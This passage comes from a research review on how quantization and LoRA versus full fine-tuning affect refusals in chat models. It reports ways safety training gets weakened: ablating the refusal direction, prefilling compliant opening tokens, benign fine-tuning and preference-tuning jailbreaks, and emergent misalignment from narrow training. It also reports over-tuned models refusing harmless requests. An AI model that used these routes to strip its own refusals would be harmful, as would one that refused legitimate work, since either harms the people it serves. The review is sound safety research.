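where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely lost the ability to refuse when the researchers did this at every layer and token position. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions.

These interventions show that the direction matters for refusal, but other directions may matter too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differ. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over unclear requests or missing abilities. But steering a model along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

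Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, argue that post-training, not architecture, determines whether refusal is concentrated or distributed in a model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that both matter. They trained three base models to refuse, using plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning, and a preference method. Training on reasoning produced the most distinctive refusal direction in all three models. But the preference method made the direction strongest in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen and in the late layers of Gemma, so architecture also had an effect.

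### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) is the usual source for the other finding. By Kaya's account, they found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of the reply and is weakest when someone supplies a compliant opening. Kaya's data on full-precision models support this. Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful replies to 6.4 percent of requests when it started the reply itself, 29.0 percent when Kaya supplied two compliant tokens, and 30.6 percent when Kaya supplied eight. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 1.6, 10.9 and 18.0 percent.

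If rounding mainly disturbs those early tokens, supplying them should remove its effect. It did in Llama, as the earlier comparison on jailbreak prompts showed. But in Qwen2.5-3B the effect grew. The 4-bit copy was 2.7 points more harmful than the original with no supplied tokens and 6.8 points more harmful with two. The first-token explanation therefore fits only one of the two models whose behaviour clearly shifted.

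### How few weights refusal depends on

To find which weights produce refusal, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested the hybrid on requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. In one pair of models, copying the attention weights restored 10 of 30 refusals on a standard test, while copying the weights of the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, restored 27. When the researchers added MLP blocks one at a time, choosing the most effective block at each step, layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. In five of the six, adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the layers' effects aren't additive.

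Other estimates vary widely. Zong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues that traced safety to about 3 percent of parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues cite studies that point to 50 attention heads, 5 percent of neurons or a single neuron. These studies partly measure different things, because the smallest set of components that can break refusal need not be the set that produces it.

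Rounding might do more damage to a behaviour that depends on few weights. Suppose N weights contribute equally to a behaviour and their rounding errors are independent. Their combined effect grows in proportion to N, while their combined error grows only with √N. A behaviour that depends on 3 percent of the weights then has about six times the relative error of one that depends on all of them (1/√0.03 ≈ 5.8). But safety training may give those few weights a stronger effect on the reply, which would widen the margins and offset the larger relative error.

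### The geometric argument

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by the same researchers, makes the most detailed argument that refusal is especially vulnerable to rounding. It examines the key-value (KV) cache, where a model stores keys and values for every earlier token. Keys determine how much attention later tokens give that token, and values hold the information those later tokens receive. The cache takes up much of the memory in long conversations, so operators often round it. The weights stay in 16 bits, unlike in the 4-bit copies discussed so far.

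Let h be an activation vector with d dimensions, and suppose refusal depends on a subspace of k of them. The "energy" of a vector is its squared length. The study defines α as the energy per dimension in the safety subspace, divided by the average energy per dimension:

α = (safety energy / k) / (total energy / d)

If rounding adds equal noise to every dimension, and the safety subspace has α times the average signal energy per dimension, then its signal-to-noise ratio is α times that of the whole vector. For example, with an average signal energy of 1 per dimension and noise of 0.01, the overall ratio is 100. If α is 0.01, the safety subspace has a signal energy of 0.01 per dimension and a ratio of 1. Perplexity might hardly change, because it depends on the whole representation, even though the refusal signal would be no stronger than the noise.

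The weak point is the value of α. Xu and colleagues assume that it lies between 0.001 and 0.01, which would make refusal 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable and would explain why refusals can disappear while perplexity stays flat. They do not derive this range from the small number of refusal directions, and they couldn't, because their own proof shows that a subspace with few dimensions can carry either more or less energy than average.

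Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, computed refusal directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B at six depths. The distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 33 to 61 times the typical spread of a single dimension within either group. A direction that separates prompts this strongly is unlikely to have as little as a hundredth of the average energy. This evidence is indirect, because Varshney measured the activations passed between layers instead of cached keys, and α also counts any part of the activations that is the same for every prompt.

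### Outlier channels

Another part of the argument doesn't depend on α. Each dimension of a key or value vector is a channel, and a few outlier channels have far larger ranges than the rest. If a whole layer shares one scale, the channel with the widest range, R, sets the step size for every channel. At 3 bits, the step is R/7 (about 0.14R). A channel with a range of 0.1R is narrower than one step, so nearly all its values may be rounded to the same level.

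Giving each channel its own scale removes this problem. By the s²/12 formula, the squared error of a channel is proportional to the square of the range used to set its step. Separate scales therefore reduce the average squared error in the safety channels by the fraction

1 − (mean squared range of the safety channels)/R²

If the safety channels all have ranges of 0.1R, the formula gives 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so separate scales remove 99 percent of the squared error. With ranges of 0.9R, they remove only 19 percent, because those channels already had almost the right scale. The formula assumes that values spread over many steps, so it is least accurate for very narrow channels, where the predicted benefit is greatest.

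Xu and colleagues tested the idea by rounding each model's most sensitive layer to 3 bits. DeepSeek-7B lost 33.3 percent of its refusals with a single scale, but only 4.2 percent when every channel had its own. The loss fell by a smaller proportion in Qwen2.5-7B, from 68.8 to 31.2 percent. They also tried a rotation that spreads outliers over many channels before rounding. In Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, the rotation cut the share of lost refusals from 91.7 percent to zero, but in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the share from 80.2 to 92.4 percent. Outliers clearly cause much of the damage in Gemma, but something else must also be damaging refusals in Qwen.

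### Eleven models with a rounded cache

The full experiment covered eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and 1,894 prompts, of which 541 tested instruction-following instead of safety. The researchers rounded keys and values as each model ran, and a judge model labelled the replies. They mainly measured the share of original refusals that turned into compliance.

Mistral-7B lost 50 of its 328 refusals, the 15.2 percent mentioned earlier, when its cache was rounded to 4 bits. Its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original, which makes this the study's best example of a loss that a perplexity check would miss. The net loss may be smaller, because the measure ignores any new refusals among the 192 of 520 prompts that the unrounded model had failed to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern at 3 bits, losing only 1.7 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose to 31.0.

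The precision at which refusals collapsed ranged from 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B to 2 bits in Llama and Gemma. At 6 bits, Qwen's perplexity was 1,803 times the original and its instruction-following score had fallen from 69.5 to 16.8 percent, so the whole model was failing. Yi-1.5-9B failed in a similar way at 2 bits. In one test it lost 54.9 percent of its refusals of unsafe prompts, while its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0 to 85.2 percent, so it had stopped telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

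Although 8-bit weights have generally preserved refusals, an 8-bit cache doesn't always do so. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3 percent of its refusals when vLLM, a widely used serving program, stored the cache in an 8-bit floating-point format, compared with 0.2 percent when the cache used evenly spaced 8-bit levels.

Xu and colleagues also rounded the cache one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the first layer's cache to 3 bits removed 82.9 percent of refusals and rounding the last layer's removed 56.3 percent, while rounding any other layer's removed at most 1.6 percent. In Mistral-7B, 11 of the 32 layers each removed over 10 percent when rounded. How widely refusal is spread across layers can depend on the prompts. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of 48 layers each removed over 10 percent on a 63-prompt test, but none removed more than 5.9 percent on the 520-prompt test.

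Rounding only the cached keys caused at least three quarters of the damage in eight of nine models. This is compatible with the finding by Zong and colleagues that refusal is mostly in the MLP weights. They used transplants to find the weights that give a model its refusals, and the cache experiments show what information must stay intact for those weights to work. A refusal learned in the MLPs can still fail if attention no longer passes them a usable representation of the request.

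### Recovering refusals in the cache

The study's repair procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and requires no training. The user rounds one layer at a time to find the sensitive ones, then compares shared and separate scales in the most sensitive layer. Based on the results, the user chooses whether to keep some layers' caches in 16 bits, give every group of 64 channels its own scale, or do both.

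Keeping the first two layers in 16 bits reduced the share of refusals Qwen2.5-7B lost from 90.3 to 1.9 percent, using 7 percent more cache memory. Quantizing in groups of 64 reduced Gemma's loss at 2 bits from 91.8 to 2.7 percent. These are the study's headline recoveries of about 97 percent. Mistral, the model whose loss had not shown up in perplexity, recovered only 52 percent. Protecting more layers didn't always help, as Qwen lost 0.6 percent of its refusals with three layers protected and 5.8 percent with four.

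The repairs are better supported than the theory used to choose between them. The decision table calls for combining both repairs on Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, but the reported result for each model comes from only one repair. No model scored below 30 percent, the cut-off for the case where refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, so that part of the theory is essentially untested.

The outlier argument also applies poorly to rounded weights. Common 4-bit formats give each block of 32 or 64 weights its own scale, much like the fix that worked for Gemma's cache. If 4-bit weights damage refusal in particular, a shared scale is probably not the main reason.

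### The refusal direction after weight rounding

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recomputed the refusal direction in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They compared each new direction with the original model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was between 0.99 and 0.996 after 8-bit rounding or AWQ, and between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning, which sets some weights to zero. They conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal mechanism.

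Their evidence doesn't establish this. They report attack success rates for the pruned models but not for the quantized ones. One pruned copy of Llama-2 had a cosine of only 0.351, but its attack success rate on plain harmful requests barely changed, from 16 to 17 percent. The four lowest cosines also compare directions taken from different token positions, so they partly reflect the choice of position. The one pruned model whose direction came from the same layer and position as its original's had a cosine of 0.902.

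Varshney raises another problem, which is that a cosine between two estimated directions depends on how many prompts went into them. If researchers split n prompts of each kind into two halves and compute a direction from each half, the expected cosine is about

1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where d is the number of dimensions and ρ is the separation measured earlier, 33 to 61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 89 prompts of each kind, the formula gives 0.982 for an unchanged model. Varshney argues that the published 0.996 can't count as evidence of preservation because n is missing. However, Chhabra and Khalili do state that they used 128 prompts of each kind. With that number, and Varshney's separation carried over to the larger Llama-2, the formula gives 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how separation scales with model width. The published figure is above both, so this objection mostly fails.

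In Varshney's own test, the refusal direction in an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B had a cosine of 0.9999 with the direction in the original. For a 4-bit copy, the cosine was 0.965, compared with 0.980 between directions computed from two halves of the prompts within that copy. The gap is almost three times the variation between random splits, so the direction probably rotated. Varshney also collected 45,000 replies but withheld the refusal rates because nobody had checked the phrase-matching classifier against human labels, so it is unknown whether any rotation affected refusals.

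### Internal measurements in builds that refuse less

Kadadekar examined the internals of the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ models whose refusal rates appeared in the audits. In every quantized copy, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with that of the 16-bit original, even in copies whose refusal rate had fallen by up to 68 points. Changes in the model's uncertainty about the first token and in its confidence separated dangerous copies from the rest no better. The tests could have missed moderate effects, since with 17 models and copies only a correlation stronger than about 0.48 would be significant.

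Kadadekar also identified "safety-associated" neurons, the 5 percent in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, a difference far too large to be chance. But the same was true in harmless copies as well as dangerous ones, so the extra error doesn't predict which copies fail. It may not be specific to safety either, since neurons that respond strongly may have larger weights. A useful control would be neurons that respond strongly to some unrelated distinction.

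The software difference described earlier could have affected the refusal losses but not these internal measurements, which compare 16-bit and quantized models in the same library. The internal direction did not change, which is what one would expect if the software caused some of the lost refusals.

Even without that problem, a model can lose refusals while the cosine stays high. Suppose rounding adds the same vector c to the activations of every prompt. The harmful and harmless averages both move by c, so their difference is unchanged and the cosine stays at exactly 1. But every prompt has moved by c·r̂ along the refusal direction, and refusals with small margins may flip. Varshney simulated such a shift in a classifier. It ranked examples exactly as well as before, but its accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5 to 55.0 percent.

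### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya measured this movement directly by projecting each build's activation just before it began generating onto the original refusal direction, then comparing the result with the 16-bit model's. A lower projection should mean more compliance. The table shows the change in projection beside the percentage-point change in harmful or fulfilled requests. The two models' projections are not on a common scale.

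| Model and error | Start of the reply | Projection | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | supplied | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | supplied | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | its own | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | its own | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, double error | its own | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | supplied | +0.11 | 0.0 |

The main 4-bit builds moved in the expected direction in both models. But Qwen's projection fell most in the test where its behaviour did not clearly change, and when Llama's compliance dropped most, its projection moved opposite to the expected direction. Across all the real and artificial errors, the rank correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 in Qwen (not significant) and −0.54 in Llama (barely significant).

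Qwen's projection also seems to respond to disturbance in general. If the effect were proportional, reversing the rounding error would have raised the projection by about 0.80, but it rose by only 0.13. One Gaussian error lowered it by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. Later layers may compensate for some of these changes, or refusal may depend on other directions that a single projection doesn't measure.

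Concentration is still a good reason to expect refusal to be sensitive to rounding, because flips are less likely to cancel when many refusals depend on the same few directions. But none of these studies found an internal measurement that reliably predicts which rounded models will lose refusals. The most promising candidate would be the change in each prompt's refusal margin at the output, because it shows whether rounding moved the prompt toward or away from refusal and includes the effect of every layer. Measuring it requires running the rounded model on harmful prompts, and letting the model finish its replies and judging those takes little extra work.

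## Whether LoRA protects safety training better than full fine-tuning

Unlike rounding, fine-tuning changes a model's weights specifically to reduce error on the training data. LoRA restricts those changes to a few directions in each matrix, so people often expect an aligned model to keep its refusals when they train it on a harmless task this way. Whether developers can also use LoRA to teach safety is a separate but related question, because if a small update can install refusals, a small update can presumably remove them too.

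### Why a low-rank update might forget less

A rank-16 adapter can change how a matrix with 4096 inputs responds to only 16 independent input directions, while full fine-tuning can change its response to all 4096. If refusal depends on an input direction unrelated to the training task, then on average only 16/4096, or 0.4 percent, of that direction's squared length lies in the space spanned by the adapter's 16 directions.

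Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics with both methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and tested the models on common sense and school science. After instruction tuning on code, the average score on those tests was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA. The rank-64 model had also learned less, scoring 0.417 on a programming test after four epochs (passes through the data), while full fine-tuning reached 0.497. But a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on the programming test and still forgot less.

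LoRA's advantage nearly disappeared in mathematics. After 16 epochs of instruction tuning, the rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.567 on the forgetting tests and the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.559. Full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, so the difference isn't just a result of learning less. It also reports an exception in RoBERTa-base, a small older language model, where LoRA forgot more at large learning rates. LoRA can still cause considerable forgetting, though. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA substantially lowered performance on the model's earlier abilities, and a penalty on the adapter recovered about 4 percentage points.

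These tests of knowledge and language ability are an imperfect guide to refusals. Biderman and colleagues started from a Llama-2-7B without chat training, which had no trained refusals to lose. A model can also retain nearly all its knowledge and still change which requests it refuses.

### A rank limit does not limit size or direction

The first-order formula derived earlier for rounding errors also applies to a learned update. If training changes a matrix by ΔW, the refusal margin changes by about ⟨G, ΔW⟩, where G holds the margin's sensitivity to every weight. At a single token position, G is the product of two vectors,

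G = g xᵀ

where x is the input and g the margin's sensitivity to the output, so G has rank one.

Let the size of an update be c, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The update of that size that lowers the margin most is

ΔW = −c · g xᵀ / (|g||x|)

which also has rank one and lowers the margin by c|g||x|. To first order, full fine-tuning can't lower it further with an update of the same size. A random full-rank update of that size to a 4096 by 4096 matrix typically changes the margin by only c|g||x|/4096. The direction of an update can therefore matter thousands of times more than its rank, and even the strictest rank limit allows the most damaging direction.

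A real prompt has many tokens, and each can add its own product to G. Different harmful prompts also have different gradients. But if refusal depends on a few shared directions, as studies of the refusal direction suggest, one low-rank update can lower the margins for many prompts at once.

Harmless training might make the model more likely to answer harmful requests because harmful and harmless requests share much of their activations, such as those produced by the chat template just before the reply begins. If every training example ends in a helpful answer, training favors any change that makes the model more likely to answer. An adapter that responds to these shared activations will have that effect on harmful requests too.

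Rank doesn't limit the size of the update either. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analysed a simplified model of attention and found signs of an abrupt transition to forgetting as the low-rank update grows. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, the expected size of the first update doesn't depend on rank when the adapter's output is scaled by α/r. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a rank-1 adapter with α = 256 in one setup and rank-32 adapters with α = 64 in another, so with this scaling and the same learning rate, the rank-1 adapter's first update would be four times as large.

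### Direct comparisons on harmless data

Much of the research on this problem goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with answers, after removing 1,902 examples related to safety. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 0.3 percent before fine-tuning to 16.1 percent after full fine-tuning and 25.2 percent after LoRA.

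LoRA looks clearly worse in that comparison, but the two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples that go into each update). Qi, Zeng and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning with other settings:

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Most harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 0.3% |
| Full | 0.00002 | 128 | 16.1% |
| Full | 0.00002 | 16 | 23.6% |
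| Full | 0.00005 | 128 | 34.2% |
| Full | 0.00005 | 16 | 46.4% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 16 | 25.2% |

When both methods use a batch size of 16, the gap shrinks from 9.1 points to 1.6, or about five replies out of 330. The original comparison gave LoRA about eight times as many updates, because one epoch of Alpaca takes roughly 3,100 updates at LoRA's batch size of 16 and 390 at the batch size of 128 used for full fine-tuning. Changing only the settings of full fine-tuning moved the rate by 30 points, over three times the original gap. The experiment is good evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals under either method, but it doesn't show which method weakens them more.

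In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found that after preference tuning on harmless data, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85 percent of harmful requests when tuned with LoRA and 63 percent when fully fine-tuned.

Image generators show the opposite pattern. In *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for such models, harmless fine-tuning through LoRA generally eroded safety less than full fine-tuning did, and the erosion grew as the rank rose from 4 to 16. *SPQR* attributes this to ordinary image-caption pairs giving little training signal along safety-related directions. That may be less true of chat data, in which every example shows a model answering a request. Safety in an image generator also doesn't depend on a choice between the opening words of a refusal and those of an answer, so the result is weak evidence about refusals in a language model.

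### Larger studies without full fine-tuning

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, but they compared parameter-efficient methods only with one another. They collected the settings of nearly 50,000 adapters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that about 96 percent used LoRA. They trained four chat models with LoRA and three alternatives. IA3 learns vectors that rescale some of the model's activations, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning train extra vectors that go in front of the user's text. They had 235 chat variants after excluding those that failed to run or had lost most of their conversational ability, and they trained another 96 variants on coding tasks.

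Llama Guard 2 classified the replies to 330 harmful requests. Across the chat variants, the share of safe replies fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA3 were generally safer than the two prompt-based methods. P-Tuning's results varied most, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, compared with 3.1 for IA3. Models tuned on coding tasks tended to be less safe than the original models, but matched runs on chat and coding data did not differ significantly.

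The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the method. Llama-3-8B, which gave safe replies to 93.9 percent of requests before fine-tuning, was comparatively stable. Mistral-7B started at 55.2 percent, and its changes had a standard deviation of 14.8 points. These two results fit the earlier account of margins. Gemma-7B fits less well, because it started at 92.1 percent but was the only model with a significant average decline. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that Gemma may be more fragile because its safety-related neurons, as an earlier study found, lie mainly in the first and last layers.

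LoRA's good safety record here could come partly from learning too little. Four of the six chat settings used a learning rate of 0.00002, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, and LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher. Taraghi and colleagues found only small safety differences between learning rates, which counts against this explanation. But they excluded variants that failed to run, mostly ones with high learning rates or particular combinations of method and dataset, so their results may understate the effect of learning rate on safety.

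### How harm changes during training

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested only LoRA, but they tracked how well each model had learned its task. They trained two Llama and two Qwen3 models on five datasets, using ranks of 16 and 64 and adapters on either two attention matrices or all the linear layers. At each of five epochs, they sent the models 1,840 harmful requests. Harm generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the training task kept improving. The researchers don't know why harm fell.

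Qi, Zeng and colleagues found a similar decline in some cases. After one, three and five epochs on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to 31.8, 27.3 and 23.0 percent of requests. Fully fine-tuned Llama-2 changed less, from 16.1 to 16.7 and then 13.0 percent. A comparison after a single epoch may therefore measure one method near its peak of harm and the other before or after its own peak.

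The final results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues also depended on the task. The table compares each original model with its most accurate checkpoint.

| Model and task | Task accuracy | Replies that Llama Guard called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 45.9 → 68.5% | 5.1 → 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science with reasoning | 48.1 → 74.1% | 5.1 → 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, yes/no questions | 42.1 → 87.3% | 9.4 → 17.1% |
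| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 57.7 → 72.8% | 27.0 → 8.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 78.2 → 86.9% | 27.0 → 48.7% |

Most of the apparent harm in the last row probably comes from the single-letter replies that Llama Guard mislabelled as unsafe. Measuring the replies' perplexity helps detect such cases, because checkpoints with more incoherent replies also had higher harm scores.

Even when replies are coherent, the measured effect on safety can depend on the benchmark and judge. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original on requests from SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set from another benchmark, BeaverTails. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca, its harm score fell between the first and last epochs, but it complied with harmful requests more often. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning could therefore favour either method.

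### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Testing for this after LoRA training shows whether a low-rank update limits the change in behaviour to the subject of the training data.

LoRA often doesn't protect safety training better than full fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* builds on a 2025 demonstration of emergent misalignment that used a single rank-1 adapter, but questions how robust the phenomenon is. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used rank-32 LoRA to produce emergently misaligned models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For models of up to 20 billion weights, this took two epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate it used for other kinds of misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and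 Training Methods* (2026) also used rank 32, and each training run took 20 to 75 minutes on a single data-centre processor.

These experiments show that a low-rank update can have broad effects. They don't show what harmless data would do, because the training data taught bad behaviour directly. They also used only adapters, so they can't show whether full fine-tuning would have spread the behaviour further.

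### Teaching refusal through LoRA

Training a model to solve problems step by step often weakens its refusals. A second round of safety training can restore them but tends to weaken the model's reasoning, a loss researchers call the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid this loss by training only a rank-1 adapter.

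They trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then tested the models' safety on 310 harmful requests and a second benchmark, and their reasoning on mathematics, science and programming. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but lowered their reasoning scores. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the original level, with slight losses in some cases and gains in others.

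In the 14-billion-weight model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best trade-off of the ranks tested. Adapting 16 middle layers was often sufficient. Within the MLP blocks, adapting only the matrix that expands each token's representation gave the best results. This agrees with the transplant experiments described earlier, in which the middle-layer MLPs restored most refusals.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that full fine-tuning changes directions that safety doesn't need. For most layers of the 14-billion-weight model, the full update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Stable rank is the sum of an update's squared entries divided by the square of its strongest effect in any one direction, so it roughly counts the directions that matter. They then analysed a linear model that already performs one task and learns another. In that model, damage to the old task grows roughly as

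(adapter rank − rank the new task needs) / (number of dimensions the old task uses)

If refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 16, the excess is 15. The ratio of this excess to the number of dimensions an ability uses is 0.015 for an ability that uses 1,000 dimensions and 0.3 for one that uses 50. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA protects complex abilities best. Consistent with this, LoRA lost its advantage when Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

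The result therefore doesn't cover most chat models. The tests also left out jailbreaks, and the main comparison of safety with reasoning doesn't show how often the models refused harmless requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained for ten epochs with LoRA and five with full fine-tuning. This difference matters less than usual because they plotted every epoch of both methods, so a reader can compare equally safe models.

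Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, did find an advantage for LoRA in instruction-tuned models. They trained three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies, then tested them on other jailbreaks and on general ability. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Mathematics | Knowledge (MMLU) |
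|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| LoRA | 7.80 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 45.8 | 54.5 |
| full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 32.6 | 9.3 |
| LoRA | 0.45 | 45.6 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70 | 10.0 | 56.8 |
| full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| LoRA | 7.15 | 12.6 | 53.4 |

Full fine-tuning nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it also ruined two of the models for ordinary use. Guessing would score about 25 percent on MMLU's four-option questions, so their scores of 9.3 and 6.3 suggest that they often gave no usable answer. Mou and colleagues read some of the replies and found that the fully fine-tuned models frequently refused harmless requests, so some of the models' apparent safety is probably just a tendency to refuse everything.

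Adding 12,000 general examples to the full fine-tuning data repaired most of this damage but lost much of the safety. Llama's MMLU score rose to 63.4 percent, but its attack success rate also rose, to 15.3 percent, not far below its starting level. LoRA on safety data alone did better on both mathematics and attack resistance. However, the comparison has only one result per recipe. An earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate might have let full fine-tuning reach LoRA's level of safety with less damage.

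LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the models were trained with direct preference optimization on the same safety data. The attack success rate for Qwen was 29.4 percent with LoRA and 16.0 percent with full fine-tuning. For Llama, the rates were 11.2 percent and 6.5 percent. For Mistral, they were 40.0 percent and nearly zero, but full fine-tuning also left Mistral barely able to answer MMLU questions. How well LoRA works for safety training therefore depends on the training objective.

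Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to the geometry of the update. The safety adapter's directions were largely perpendicular to the directions along which each weight matrix acts most strongly. This is weak evidence by itself, because two small sets of random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Stronger evidence is that adapters for code and finance were less perpendicular than the safety adapter and harmed general performance more.

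Evidence that LoRA can teach refusal weakens the case that it protects refusal. If adding an adapter BA makes a model refuse, then adding −BA, which has the same rank, removes that training exactly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman installed refusals with a rank-1 update, so another rank-1 update would be enough to undo them. Training on harmless data may never produce such an update, but the rank limit wouldn't prevent it.

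### Learning rate and task accuracy

LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning in many ordinary cases. Thinking Machines compared the two on instruction-following and reasoning data, using ranks from 1 to 512 and a range of learning rates for each. High-rank LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning, while low-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. One experiment provided at most about 320,000 bits of feedback, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. But these experiments measured loss and reward, and two models with equal losses may still refuse different requests.

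The match depended on tuning the learning rate, and LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A study that uses the same rate for both will probably undertrain LoRA or overtrain the full model. LoRA's accuracy can also drop sharply above or below its best rate. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), LLaMA-2-7B trained with LoRA averaged 66.2 percent at a learning rate of 0.00005, 77.6 percent at 0.0002 and 61.1 percent at 0.0005.

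*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training a model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random seeds for each method. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning was 2.06 points more accurate. But LoRA was 3.4 points below its accuracy at its best learning rate, while full fine-tuning was only 0.2 points below its own best. A poor choice of learning rate could therefore account for the whole gap.

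Batch size and scaling can also make comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning misleading. Thinking Machines found that larger batches sometimes hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and that raising the rank doesn't help. Reporting rank and α isn't enough to specify an adapter's scaling, because the formula varies. With rank 32 and α = 64, the usual multiplier α/r is 2, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* uses a variant that divides α by √r, which gives 11.3.

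The most important difference to control is how much each model has learned. Suppose LoRA reaches 60 percent accuracy on a task with 8 percent harmful replies, while full fine-tuning reaches 70 percent accuracy with 12 percent harmful replies. If the fully fine-tuned model also had 8 percent harmful replies when its accuracy passed 60 percent, LoRA gave no protection, and its model had fewer harmful replies only because it had learned less of the task. Comparisons between methods built to preserve safety have a similar problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that the studies introducing SafeLoRA and SaLoRA differed in layers, rank, learning rate, epochs, test questions and judge.

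### A matched experiment

A better experiment would use LoRA and full fine-tuning to train the same aligned models on the same harmless data, with the same batch size and 16-bit precision. The data should include a task with checkable free-text answers, such as school mathematics, because safety is hard to judge in models trained to give single-letter answers. It should also include general instructions like Alpaca, which encourage the model to answer any request.

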